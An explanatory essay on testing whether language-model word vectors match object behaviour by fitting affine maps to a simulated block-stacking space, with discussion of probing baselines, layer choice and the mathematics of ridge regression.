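# Linear maps from language-model word vectors to object spaces: how the test works and what it shows about meaning

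## What the test asks

A language model trained only on text can generate the sentence "the ball rolls off the cube". Inside the model, lists of numbers stand for "ball" and for "roll". One way to find out whether those numbers match how balls behave, or only how people write about balls, is to build a second set of numbers from the objects, without using text, and look for a simple mathematical rule that converts the first set into the second. Researchers fit the rule on some words and then check where it sends other words. The idea comes from machine translation. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2023) applies it to simulated block stacking and is the central case here. It is harder to establish what a success would prove about meaning than to obtain one.

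### Words as lists of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, word parts such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. For each token it holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is often several hundred long. A vector of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that these points get their positions during training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, training adjusts its internal numbers slightly after each error, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up close together. (Some models, including BERT, learn by filling in blanked-out tokens instead.) The individual numbers usually have no readable meaning, but a vector's position relative to the others matters. Researchers often measure closeness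 by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A token's vector also changes as the model runs. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, revise it in a series of steps called layers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, each layer takes the vector from the layer below and adds first the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and then the output of a small network that works on each token separately. The vector at layer 12 is the starting vector plus everything that twelve layers have added.

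At layer 0, the vector for "dog" contains no information about the surrounding sentence. A few layers up it does, so "dog" gets a different vector in a sentence about a dog running on a road than in one about a dog trying to reach some bacon. Vectors that vary with the sentence are called contextual vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that, in three language models, a single fixed vector could account on average for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. The vectors depended most on context in the upper layers. So "the model's vector for *roll*" is shorthand for the word's vector at some layer, in some sentence.

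Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe produce static word vectors, one per word, computed from which words occur together in a large body of text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". This is a weakness in most applications but useful for this test. A static vector is a compressed record of word association with no sentence processing, so it makes a good standard of comparison.

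### Fitting a map between two spaces

To find out what a vector contains, researchers commonly train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property from another model's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard set-up, in which the language model stays unchanged and a separate classifier learns to predict from its vectors, for example, whether a word is a noun or a verb. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant.

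An affine map does the same arithmetic but returns a whole vector:

y = Wx + b

Here x is the word vector, W is a matrix (a table of weights), b is a constant vector, and y is a point in the other space. The matrix can rotate, stretch, skew or flatten the first space, and b shifts the result. An affine map cannot bend the space. Points on a straight line stay on a straight line, and a midpoint stays a midpoint.

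An invented example in two dimensions shows why this is a test. Suppose that on one sheet the word "cube" lies at (1, 1), "prism" at (2, 1), "ball" at (1, 3) and "egg" at (2, 3). On a second sheet, somebody has plotted real objects according to how they move, and cubes lie around (4, 1), prisms around (4, 2) and balls around (2, 1). An affine map between the sheets has six adjustable numbers, and these three matched pairs determine all six. The resulting map turns the first sheet a quarter-turn anticlockwise, then slides it five units to the right. It sends "egg", which wasn't used in the fitting, to (2, 2). If the real eggs are also there, the words and the objects have the same arrangement, at least for these four; if not, the arrangements differ.

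The other three words matched perfectly, but they would have matched wherever the cubes, prisms and balls had been, as long as the three words did not lie on one line, so only the egg provides evidence. This matters even more in real experiments, where a word vector has hundreds of coordinates and a map has enough adjustable numbers to match a few dozen pairs exactly. It is therefore important to test the map on held-out words, meaning words none of whose vectors were used to fit it.

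In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) mapped word vectors from one language to another. They first plotted static vectors for the English numbers "one" to "five" and the Spanish "uno" to "cinco", rotated the plots by hand, and saw nearly the same pattern in both. They found the same for a handful of animal names. They then fitted a linear map (an affine map without the constant) on 5,000 frequent English words and their Spanish translations, and tested it on the next 1,000. With vectors trained on large news collections, the correct Spanish word was the nearest one 53% of the time and among the five nearest 75% of the time. With smaller collections, the figures were 33% and 51%, compared with 13% and 24% for matching words by spelling.

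Mikolov and his co-authors attribute the resemblance to the world that speakers of both languages share, in which a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. They may be right, but both of their spaces came from text, so the result directly shows only that English words and their Spanish counterparts appear in similar contexts.

### The stacking experiment in outline

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy replaced one of the two text spaces with a space of objects. In a simulated environment, an agent placed nine kinds of object on top of a cube. A neural network trained on numerical records of these trials learned to put similar objects close together in a 64-dimensional space. The other space held contextual vectors of words in short sentences about stacking, taken from four transformers released in 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLM). They paired five vectors of each object word with five vectors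 of the corresponding object, and fitted an affine map to these training pairs by ridge regression, a least-squares method with a penalty on large weights. Then they applied the map to held-out words such as "flat", "round", "stack" and "roll" and checked which objects lay nearest. They also ran the reverse test, fitting the map on words for properties and actions and testing object names. Finally, they added five training pairs containing the tested word itself, which they call a hint, so that word was no longer held out.

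### Four claims a success might support

Suppose "roll" lands among the spheres. A reader could take that result as support for any of these claims:

1. Readout: a linear rule can recover information about the objects from the word vectors.
2. Shared structure: the word vectors and the object vectors have an arrangement in common that goes beyond word association.
3. Use: the model relies on that arrangement when it produces its output.
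4. Reference: the model's words refer to objects, as "Paris" refers to a city.

Each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

The test bears directly on readout, but a good score still needs a baseline, because a probe can memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a remedy by Hewitt and Liang, who also trained a probe on random labels and subtracted its score on those from its score on the real ones. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure and more flexible probes badly, which is a reason to prefer a linear map. If the map puts held-out words in the right place clearly more often than chance, the readout claim is well supported.

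Shared structure is harder to establish because people write about balls rolling. "Ball" and "roll" occur in the same passages, so vectors that record only which words occur together may well place the two close to each other. A map that sends "ball" to the spheres will then tend to send "roll" near them too. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces geometric patterns in both static vectors and transformers to regularities in which words occur together. Barenholtz measured how much such regularities can predict on their own by rerunning published probing studies with static vectors in place of a language model's. Averaging the static vectors of the words in a place name predicted the place's latitude and longitude with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.50 to 0.59. The original study had reported 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2, a much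 larger system that processes the name through many layers. Word association therefore accounted for a good part of the result, though the transformer still predicted location clearly better. Barenholtz closed much of that gap by using static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which record the words that appear around mentions of one particular place rather than around the separate words in its name.

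A score on the stacking test is therefore little evidence of shared structure until we know the floor, the score that simple inputs such as static vectors or spelling would reach. Another complication is that one of the stacking sentences describes cubes as flat on all sides. Attention brings in information from neighbouring tokens, so a contextual vector for "flat" taken from that sentence may already carry traces of "cubes".

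It is fair to say that word association is itself a record of the world, so a model that has learned it has learned something true about balls. This explains well why readout succeeds at all, but it gives no reason to think the model has learned more than that record.

The probe is trained separately from the language model, so it can succeed even if the language model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the stacking experiment, the four transformers had no task beyond encoding sentences, and the researchers copied out the vectors and did the rest. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the relevant part of a vector while the model is running and see whether its output changes.

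Some philosophers call information in a system a "representation" only if the system uses it. According to *Use and usability* (2026), decodable information in one brain area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion from Harding, under which a system must use the information to perform some task. By that standard, a well-fitted map does not show that a language model represents roundness.

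Reference raises a different kind of question. The literature calls words "grounded" when they connect to something other than words, but writers have several connections in mind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

- referential grounding ties a word or an internal state to a thing in the world;
- sensorimotor grounding ties it to stored perceptions and movements;
- relational grounding ties it to other words;
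- communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other;
- epistemic grounding ties an expression to entries in a store of facts.

The stacking map comes closest to the sensorimotor kind, since it links word vectors to vectors learned from an agent's handling of objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such a link cannot settle reference, because it joins one representation to another without explaining what ties the second one to the world. In the stacking experiment, the researchers supplied part of the connection themselves by choosing which word vector went with which object.

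Their own answer is that reference depends on a system's causal history, and that some text-only models may have the right history, particularly after training on human feedback. They hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient. If they are right, a model's words could refer to balls even if nobody had ever fitted a map, and a perfect map would not settle whether they do. Bender and Koller, whose argument about form and meaning is Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy's starting point, are far more doubtful about text-only models. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy write only that grounding words in their sense "could enable" models to link utterances to communicative intents, and that the matter needs further investigation.

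### An earlier test that used prompts

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested a related question on whole models. They wrote small worlds out as text and put labelled examples in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, rather than fitting a map. For directions, the world was a grid of zeros with a single 1, and the answer was a word such as "left" or "northeast". For colours, it was the three numbers of an RGB code, which specify a colour on a screen. They tested four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion.

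The more informative of their two experiments tested concepts that the prompt had not shown. A prompt might give examples of north, east and northeast and then ask about a grid whose answer was "south". GPT-3's first answer was right 28% of the time for spatial words, 30% for compass directions and 23% for colours. (The paper's text puts the colour figure above 40%, but its results table gives 23%.) A random pick scores 16% among the six spatial words, 13% among the eight compass words and close to 0% among the 367 colour names. The GPT-2 models scored between 6% and 14% throughout. Counting GPT-3's three best answers raised the spatial score to 64%, but three different random guesses from six words would reach 50%. The scoring was also lenient, accepting "red" for "deep tuscan red".

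Web text is full of colour tables, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick checked for this by rotating the worlds. In a rotated colour world, "red" is paired with a different colour code, but its relations to "blue" and "pink" are unchanged. They also built random worlds, where they assigned the names at random and so broke those relations too. GPT-3 scored 27%, 29% and 21% in rotated worlds, hardly worse than in the true ones, and 13%, 8% and 11% in random worlds. This is decent evidence that GPT-3 relied on relations between the words rather than memorised pairings.

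This design supports the use claim better than the stacking test does, because GPT-3 produced the answers itself and the relations evidently affected them. It gives weaker support for shared structure, because a model can learn from word association alone that "north" and "south" are opposites, as Patel and Pavlick acknowledge, and the rotation leaves that knowledge intact. Their worlds also had to fit into text, which rules out most of what people learn by handling things. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy say their own test differs in using a continuous simulated world instead of a grid, a simple affine map instead of a pass through the whole model, and a step from "sphere" to "round" instead of one from "left" to "right". Their object data never passed through a language model. However, the stacking experiment doesn't use the model's own answers, and every result depends on how the researchers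 built and matched the two spaces.

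## Building the object space and collecting word vectors

### What the stacking records contain

The object data came from an earlier paper, *Detecting and Accommodating Novel Types and Concepts in an Embodied Simulation Environment* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2022), in which an agent tries to stack an object on a cube in a virtual scene. The object is a second cube, a small cube, a rectangular prism, a pyramid, a sphere, an egg, a capsule, a cylinder or a cone. The agent releases it over a random point on top of the cube, without following a strategy or learning, and a game engine computes whether it stays or falls. The agent makes ten attempts in a row and keeps the object in the orientation in which it last came to rest, so a toppled cone goes back on the cube lying on its side.

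For each attempt the program records the type of object, its orientation before and after, the spot the agent chose, and the spatial relation between the two objects afterwards. It also records the object's position relative to the cube before the attempt, immediately after release, and once everything has settled. In the data that Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy used for their 2023 word-mapping experiment, this comes to 43 numbers per attempt and 10,000 attempts in all. (In 2022 they had reported 10,000 for each type of object.)

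The 43 values include the object's type, which is odd because the network has to learn to tell types apart. In 2022 the researchers left type out of the inputs, and a simple network still picked the right type out of nine 89% of the time. They do not say whether they left it out again in 2023. The earlier result suggests the motion data would have been enough to tell the types apart, but if type stayed in, distances in the object space partly reflect a label rather than behaviour.

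Some human knowledge also went into the objects' motion. In a simulation, a sphere can balance on a cube forever if nothing disturbs it, so the program gives every object a small push on release. The direction of the push comes from a hand-written description of each shape that includes its axes of symmetry. A cylinder gets a push at right angles to its long axis, and a cube or sphere gets one in a random horizontal direction. In 2022, the researchers trained a different network to notice unfamiliar types of object, and without the direction of the push among its inputs, most cylinders ended up with nearly the same vectors as cubes. The push is not in the 2023 list of inputs, but it still affected how the objects moved.

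### How the network learns which objects are alike

For training, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy used seven of the nine types. They kept attempts with cubes, small cubes, rectangular prisms and pyramids only if the object stayed on the cube, and attempts with spheres, eggs and capsules only if the object fell. They took 500 attempts of each type and rescaled the numbers to have mean zero and variance one.

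The network has four convolutional layers, in which small filters slide along the list of numbers and combine three neighbouring values at a time. A final layer turns the result into a vector of 64 numbers, scaled to length 1. Each attempt therefore becomes a point on a sphere in 64 dimensions, and the cosine similarity of two attempts is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the points are arranged. The researchers used the multi-similarity loss, which *Multi-Similarity Loss with General Pair Weighting for Deep Metric Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced for finding matching photographs. Each training batch contains ten attempts of each type. Each attempt in turn serves as the anchor, to which the others are compared. Attempts of the same type as the anchor, called its positives,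 should lie closer to it than all the others, called its negatives.

Most pairs are already well placed and add little to the network's training, so the procedure starts by discarding them. Suppose the anchor is a sphere, its least similar other sphere has a similarity of 0.7, and its most similar non-sphere has a similarity of 0.65. With the margin of 0.1 that Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy used, the procedure keeps only non-spheres with a similarity above 0.6 (0.7 − 0.1) and spheres with a similarity below 0.75 (0.65 + 0.1).

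The pairs that remain go into this formula:

L = (1/m) Σᵢ { (1/α) log[1 + Σ e^(−α(Sᵢₖ − λ))] + (1/β) log[1 + Σ e^(β(Sᵢₖ − λ))] }

Here m is the number of anchors and Sᵢₖ is the similarity between anchor i and another attempt k. The first inner sum runs over the anchor's remaining positives and the second over its remaining negatives. The formula in the 2023 paper has an extra 1 inside each inner sum, probably by mistake. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy set λ to 0.5, α to 2 and β to 40. With these settings, a negative at similarity 0.6 adds about 55 to its sum, while one at 0.4 adds only 0.02. Positives differ much less, with one at 0.4 adding 1.2 and one at 0.6 adding 0.8. Training therefore mostly separates objects of different types that lie too close together.

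A pair's weight also depends on the other pairs. If one egg has a similarity of 0.7 to the sphere and another has 0.6, the closer egg gets 98% of the weight. Wang and colleagues tested discarding and weighting on photographs of 196 car models and found that both help. The nearest photograph showed the right model 77.3% of the time with the full method, 73.2% without discarding, and 67.0% with discarding but equal weights.

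The loss applies the same rule to all seven types, so it separates cubes from small cubes the same way it separates cubes from spheres. Nothing in it refers to flatness. It does rely on type labels, though, and each label corresponds to an English noun. The object space therefore contains no text, but people had already sorted its objects into types that match their words.

### Eleven classes and one main division

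To test the network, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy took 100 new attempts from each of eleven classes. The network had trained on seven of these. The other four were made up of cones and cylinders, which it had never seen. Each of these shapes was split into "flat side down" if it had stayed on the cube and "round edge down" if it had fallen. For each test item, they found the ten nearest items in a reference set. The match was correct 82% of the time, and every error confused two flat classes or two round classes.

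They describe the reference set as containing only purely flat or purely round objects, but it must have included labelled cones and cylinders. Otherwise, no cone or cylinder could have been matched correctly, and the score could not have exceeded seven elevenths, or 64%. The result is still informative because a network trained without cones gave upright cones vectors that resembled one another and mostly differed from those of other objects.

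The clean split between flat and round objects is weaker evidence, because the researchers had filtered the data by outcome. In the training set, every flat object stayed on the cube and every round one fell off, and the inputs included the object's final position. A rule that checked only whether the object ended up on the cube would have separated the two groups perfectly without any information about shape. In the raw data, cubes placed too near the edge also fell. Those cubes would have shown whether the network had learned about flatness or only about falling, but the filter removed them. An upright cylinder that fell for the same reason would presumably have counted as "round edge down".

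When the researchers plotted 800 test vectors, the points formed two broad regions, one flat and one round, which limits what a mapped word can show. The experiment's five word pairs (flat/round, stack/roll, stable/unstable, stand/fall and block/ball) all test the same distinction, because in each pair one word goes with the objects that stayed and the other with the objects that fell. A map that sent "round", "roll", "unstable", "fall" and "ball" to a single point among the spheres, and their opposites to a single point among the cubes, would pass all five tests without distinguishing a shape from a movement.

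The space contains some finer detail, since the network could often tell a pyramid from a cube. A stricter test could require the linear map to place "pyramid" among the pyramids. In 2022 the researchers also noted that the small cube's height affects its recorded position, so "small" might be testable too. They acknowledged that stacking reveals only some differences between objects, and that irregular shapes might need other tasks, such as fitting objects into holes.

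In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) built a simulated target with more distinctions. They pushed or threw 39 objects in a virtual room and trained a network, without type labels, to predict where each object would go next. They then trained linear probes to tell from the network's vectors whether an object can roll, slide, stack, bounce, contain something or fit in a grasping hand. Objects can share one of these properties and differ in another. A wine bottle and a box can both contain things, for example, but the bottle rolls more easily. The probes worked on objects left out of their training, and even for stacking, which never happened in the simulation.

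Merullo and colleagues also ran the probes on a network with random weights. It beat a trained video model on all six properties, and training it on the motion data often, but not always, improved its results further. Much of the information was therefore already in the raw coordinates. Running the same check on the stacking space would show how much the similarity learning adds to the 43 numbers.

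### The sentences behind the word vectors

To get vectors for words in context, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 40 short sentences about stacking each type of object, and 20 each about blocks and balls, used as synonyms for cubes and spheres. They give the total as 440, although nine sets of 40 and two of 20 make 400. From these sentences they chose the most frequent relevant words. Some were still rare, and "stand" and "fall" together left only ten vectors for testing.

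Words in generated sentences keep the intended sense, whereas in ordinary text "roll" may be something to eat and "flat" may be a place to live. But generated sentences state the answer. One prompt that Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy showed in a conference talk asked ChatGPT for sentences about how blocks "are flat on all sides and can be stacked", so the link between blocks and flatness was already in the prompt. The sentences also name the objects, which can help a tested word map to the right region.

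*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) gives some idea of how much this can matter, though its target was different. The study trained linear probes to predict attributes of things, such as "is dangerous", from vectors for their names. GPT-4o wrote one set of sentences about each thing and another set that avoided those attributes. With 50 sentences per word, avoiding the attributes lowered the score only from 44.4 to 43.8. This result is less reassuring for stacking than for that experiment. The study's sentences covered 1,854 nouns, whereas the stacking sentences repeat a few facts about a few shapes, and the words under test include the property words themselves.

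### Which layer, which piece and how many sentences

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy ran the sentences through their four transformers. XLM's vectors have 2,048 numbers each, and the other three models' vectors have 768. For each occurrence of a word, they added up its vectors from the last four layers. If the model had split the word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

They give no reason for choosing the last four layers, but many researchers do the same. The habit probably goes back to *BERT* (2018), which introduced the BERT model and compared its layers on finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Joining the last four layers end to end scored 96.1, a weighted sum of them 95.9, the last layer alone 94.9 and the input layer 91.0. *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF* (2019) adopted the sum of four layers for the same kind of task. These results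 may not carry over to object spaces, because whether "Washington" is a person or a place depends heavily on the sentence, unlike whether spheres are round. The 2018 comparison also put a sizeable trained network on top of the vectors, which could extract information that a linear map would miss.

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) does give one reason to use upper layers. It found that a probe got steadily better at identifying a word's semantic class in its sentence at higher layers of BERT, though the gains levelled off near the top.

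The evidence suggests that lower layers capture a word's general meaning better than upper layers. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, fed single words to BERT models in several languages and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings. The correlation was 0.561 when they averaged the layers up to the sixth, and 0.218 for the top six. They also mapped the word vectors of one language onto those of another, as Mikolov and his co-authors had done. The lower layers scored 0.432 and the upper ones 0.230, on a scale where 1 means that the correct translation always came first. This translation test is the closest evidence to the stacking case because it also maps one space onto another, although its words were given without surrounding sentences.

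The choice of layer matters less when the words appear in sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used ridge regression to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness, from every layer of ten models, including larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. After they subtracted the score on shuffled data, the final layer was never the best. But when the words appeared in sentences, the models kept 80 to 90% of their best score across much of their depth. So using the last four layers probably made the stacking experiment's results worse, though perhaps not by much.

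Using the earliest layers does not solve the problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe can identify the token most easily from those layers. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) leaves out layer 0 because its vectors tend to reflect the word's identity. It is safest to report the score at every layer, or to choose the layer using words left out of the final test.

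Oneata and colleagues show how much these choices can change a result. The table gives some of their scores for predicting attributes. Each score is the probe's F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Model | How they took the word vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Word alone, input layer | 18.8 |
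| Gemma | Same, with a space before the word | 32.8 |
| Gemma | 10 sentences, last layer, average of the word's tokens | 44.9 |
| Gemma | 10 sentences, last layer, the word's last token only | 48.8 |
| Gemma | 10 sentences, layers 9–18, last token only | 49.8 |
| DeBERTa | 10 sentences, last layer | 31.4 |
| DeBERTa | 10 sentences, layers 0–6 | 45.5 |
| BERT | 10 sentences, layers 0–6 | 33.8 |
| GloVe | Static word vector | 39.1 |

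The leading space matters because Gemma splits "aardvark" differently at the start of a text than in the middle of a sentence. The last token works better for Gemma because the model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole word. In BERT and similar models, every token receives information from both sides, so averaging is reasonable. Oneata and colleagues averaged the tokens for DeBERTa too. The DeBERTa rows are the most worrying for the stacking experiment. DeBERTa does worse than GloVe with its last layer but better with its lower layers, so a researcher who tried only the last layer would have concluded that the transformer adds nothing to word association. BERT, one of the four models in the stacking experiment, stayed below GloVe even with its lower layers.

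The remaining choice is whether to use a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, as Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy did, or to average over many sentences. Separate vectors preserve each sentence's effect on the word. In *semantic-features*, Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict human ratings of words from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT vectors, then compared "I sent London the letter" with "I sent the letter to London". In the first sentence, London must be somebody who can receive a letter. With vectors from BERT's eighth layer, the predicted rating for having a fixed location was 1.83 in the first sentence and 3.43 in the second, while the rating for having a body was 1.00 in the first and 0.26 in the second. Across 450 such pairs, the effect was particularly strong in layers 6 to 9. A stacking test could similarly check whether "cylinder" maps to a different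 place when the cylinder is standing up than when it is lying down.

Averaging a word's vectors over several sentences gives a steadier estimate of what the word generally means. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's comparison, an average over 50 sentences did best, the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word…?" did nearly as well, and words without any sentence did worst. Ten sentences are usually enough. Vulić and colleagues gained very little by going from 10 to 100, and Oneata and colleagues gained nothing by going from 10 to 50. The choice of layer also depends on the number of sentences. Bommasani and colleagues found that later layers did better with averages over many mentions, according to *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020). This is another argument against late layers in the stacking experiment, which did not average over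 mentions.

Averaging also dilutes the information a word's vector takes from neighbouring words, but only if those neighbours vary. If every sentence with "flat" in it is about cubes, the average will contain as much of "cubes" as the single vectors do. Using a separate vector for each occurrence makes the test look larger than it is, because thirty occurrences of "block" and "ball" give thirty vectors for only two words.

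### Attribute lists and other targets

Researchers also commonly build the object space from lists of attributes that people write down, instead of from a simulation. Psychologists led by McRae asked participants for the properties of 541 things and collected answers such as "is green" and "grows on trees". People leave out what seems too obvious to mention. For example, the lists include teeth for tigers but not for cats. Oneata and colleagues reduced the lists to 278 attributes. To fill the gaps, they used GPT-4o to label which attributes apply to each of their 1,854 nouns. The number of things listed as laying eggs rose from 39 to 83. In a check on ten attributes, GPT-4o's labels matched 94 to 100% of what the participants had written.

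This target offers far more distinctions than the stacking space, and each probe has to work on nouns it was not trained on. Gemma's ten-point lead over GloVe is therefore decent evidence that a transformer's vectors contain more about things than static vectors do, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. But no object enters the experiment on the language side. People wrote the attributes in words, and another language model filled in the gaps. A good score shows that the word vectors agree with what people say about things, which is less than showing that they match how the things behave. (Oneata and colleagues also tested image models against the same lists.)

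Having many attributes doesn't guarantee many independent tests either. Nearly everything that "tastes good" is food, so a probe that recognises food will do well on that attribute. Oneata and colleagues measured how concentrated each attribute's examples were in one broad category. Probes scored better on the more concentrated attributes, with a correlation of 0.54 for Gemma and 0.58 for FastText's static vectors. The stacking experiment has a more extreme version of this problem, because a single division underlies all its word pairs.

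Ratings come a little closer to experience. Binder and colleagues asked people how strongly they associate a word with each of 65 aspects of experience, such as brightness, pain or arm movements. Oneata and colleagues predicted these ratings for 155 of the words, with a typical error of 0.67 points for Gemma and 0.89 for GloVe on a seven-level scale. Success here suggests that the vectors reflect people's graded judgments of their own experience. However, the participants were still responding to words, and some collections of ratings and measurements include properties of the words themselves. For example, Tikhomirova and Wulff's 58 properties include how often a word occurs, and predicting that doesn't show that the vectors capture anything about the thing the word names.

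Brain recordings don't require people to give a verbal answer. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used language-model vectors to predict brain activity in participants presented with sentences, pictures or groups of words. Vectors from the middle layers usually gave the best predictions. A good score links the vectors to how people process a concept, but it doesn't show which properties of the concept are responsible.

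Only the simulated targets use data from moving objects, so anyone who wants to claim that word vectors match physical behaviour needs similar targets. Merullo and colleagues' trajectories would work better for this than the stacking records because they support six distinctions and need no type labels, but their study did not map any word vectors into the trajectory space.

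## Fitting the affine map

Once they had both spaces, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy used ridge regression to fit the affine map between them. Working through the arithmetic step by step shows which information determines where the map places a held-out word.

### What ridge regression minimises

Call the word vectors in the training pairs x₁, x₂, … xₙ and the matching object vectors y₁, y₂, … yₙ. Ridge regression chooses the matrix W and the constant vector b that make this total as small as possible:

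Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part adds up the squared distances between each mapped word and its object. In the second part, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights in W, and the researcher picks λ, which is zero or larger, to set the strength of the penalty on large weights. When λ is zero, the fit is ordinary least squares.

Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains that statisticians usually leave the constant out of the penalty. For least squares they can do this by centring, which means subtracting the average word vector x̄ from every word vector and the average object vector ȳ from every object vector. The solution is then

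W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ and b = ȳ − Wx̄

The columns of X are the centred word vectors, and the columns of Y are the centred object vectors in the same order. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse. When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, XXᵀ has no inverse. Adding λ to each diagonal entry makes it invertible, which is how the method got its name.

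The penalty shrinks the fit most in directions where the training words vary least. If d measures how widely the training words spread along a direction, ridge regression keeps a fraction d²/(d² + λ) of the unpenalised fit in that direction. With λ = 1, it keeps 99% where d is 10 and 20% where d is 0.5. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the scale of the vectors, which Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy do not report.

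The penalty can greatly affect the result. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, mapped vectors for photographs of faces from one image model to another and checked whether the nearest vector belonged to the same person. For most pairs of models, a penalty of 0.1 changed little. But between SAM, a model for outlining objects in pictures, and the vision-language model InternVL3, it lowered the success rate on one photo collection from 64% to 18%.

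### Fifty pairs and 768 dimensions

Five pairs for each of the nine object names make 45 training pairs, or 55 if the researchers took separate sets for cones and cylinders lying down and standing up. For BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, W has 64 × 768 = 49,152 weights, and for XLM it has 64 × 2,048 = 131,072. Each of the 64 coordinates of the object space has its own row of weights, so for the first three models the map has 768 weights and a constant to fit about 50 values per coordinate.

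Hastie notes that when there are more unknowns than equations, infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly. This assumes that no training word's vector is an exact combination of the others. It holds whatever the values are, so even if someone shuffled the pairs so that "cube" went with eggs and "sphere" with pyramids, some affine map would still match every pair exactly. A small penalty makes the fit slightly imperfect, but the fit would be almost as good for the shuffled pairs as for the real ones.

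The researchers took five vectors for "cube" from five sentences and paired each with one of five attempts at stacking a cube. Nothing connects a particular sentence with a particular attempt, yet an unpenalised map would reproduce every pair exactly. A near-perfect fit to the training pairs is therefore no evidence that the two spaces have anything in common.

Because many maps fit the pairs, the preference for small weights determines which one the researchers get, and therefore where the map places held-out words. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights. That map's output doesn't depend on any direction in which the training words don't differ. Fifty vectors can differ in at most 49 directions, so the map discards at least 719 of BERT's 768 dimensions and 1,999 of XLM's 2,048. Any information the vector for "flat" has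 in those dimensions doesn't affect where the map places the word.

### A mapped word is a mixture of training objects

There is a second way to write the solution that shows more clearly what the map does. It starts from an identity:

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) = (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ

Both sides multiply out to XᵀXXᵀ + λXᵀ. (The identity matrix on the left is 768 by 768, and the one on the right is about 50 by 50.) Multiplying by the inverse of each bracket gives Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and substituting this into the solution gives

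W = Y(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

For a new word vector x, the map then becomes

mapped x = ȳ + Σᵢ aᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ), where a = (K + λI)⁻¹k

K is XᵀX, the table of dot products between all the centred training words, and k lists the dot products between the centred new word and each training word. A dot product is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching numbers, and it is negative when the vectors point in opposite directions. Statisticians call the solution written with these dot products the dual form.

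For each word, the map predicts the average object vector plus a weighted sum of the training objects' vectors, where the weights aᵢ can be positive or negative. These weights depend only on the word vectors and the penalty, so how cubes behave when stacked has no effect on how heavily the cubes are weighted in the prediction for "flat". The map puts "flat" among the cubes when the language model already places "flat" near "cube", or near the names of other flat-sided objects.

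"Near" here differs slightly from plain similarity, for two reasons. First, centring removes whatever the object names' vectors have in common. This is useful because, as Ethayarajh found, contextual vectors do not spread out evenly in all directions in any layer of the three models he studied. Second, the inverse of K + λI corrects for overlap among the training words, so that five similar vectors for "cube" share their influence instead of counting five times. If the penalty is very small, this correction can magnify minor differences between training words and map a new word to a point its plain similarities would not suggest.

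The object space still affects the result somewhat. If the map treats "flat" as half "prism" and half "pyramid", it places "flat" halfway between the prisms and the pyramids. That position suits "flat" only if flat-sided objects lie together. In the stacking space they do, because the network had already separated flat objects from round ones. The test can therefore fail if the objects are arranged unsuitably, but when it succeeds, this is mostly due to similarities between words.

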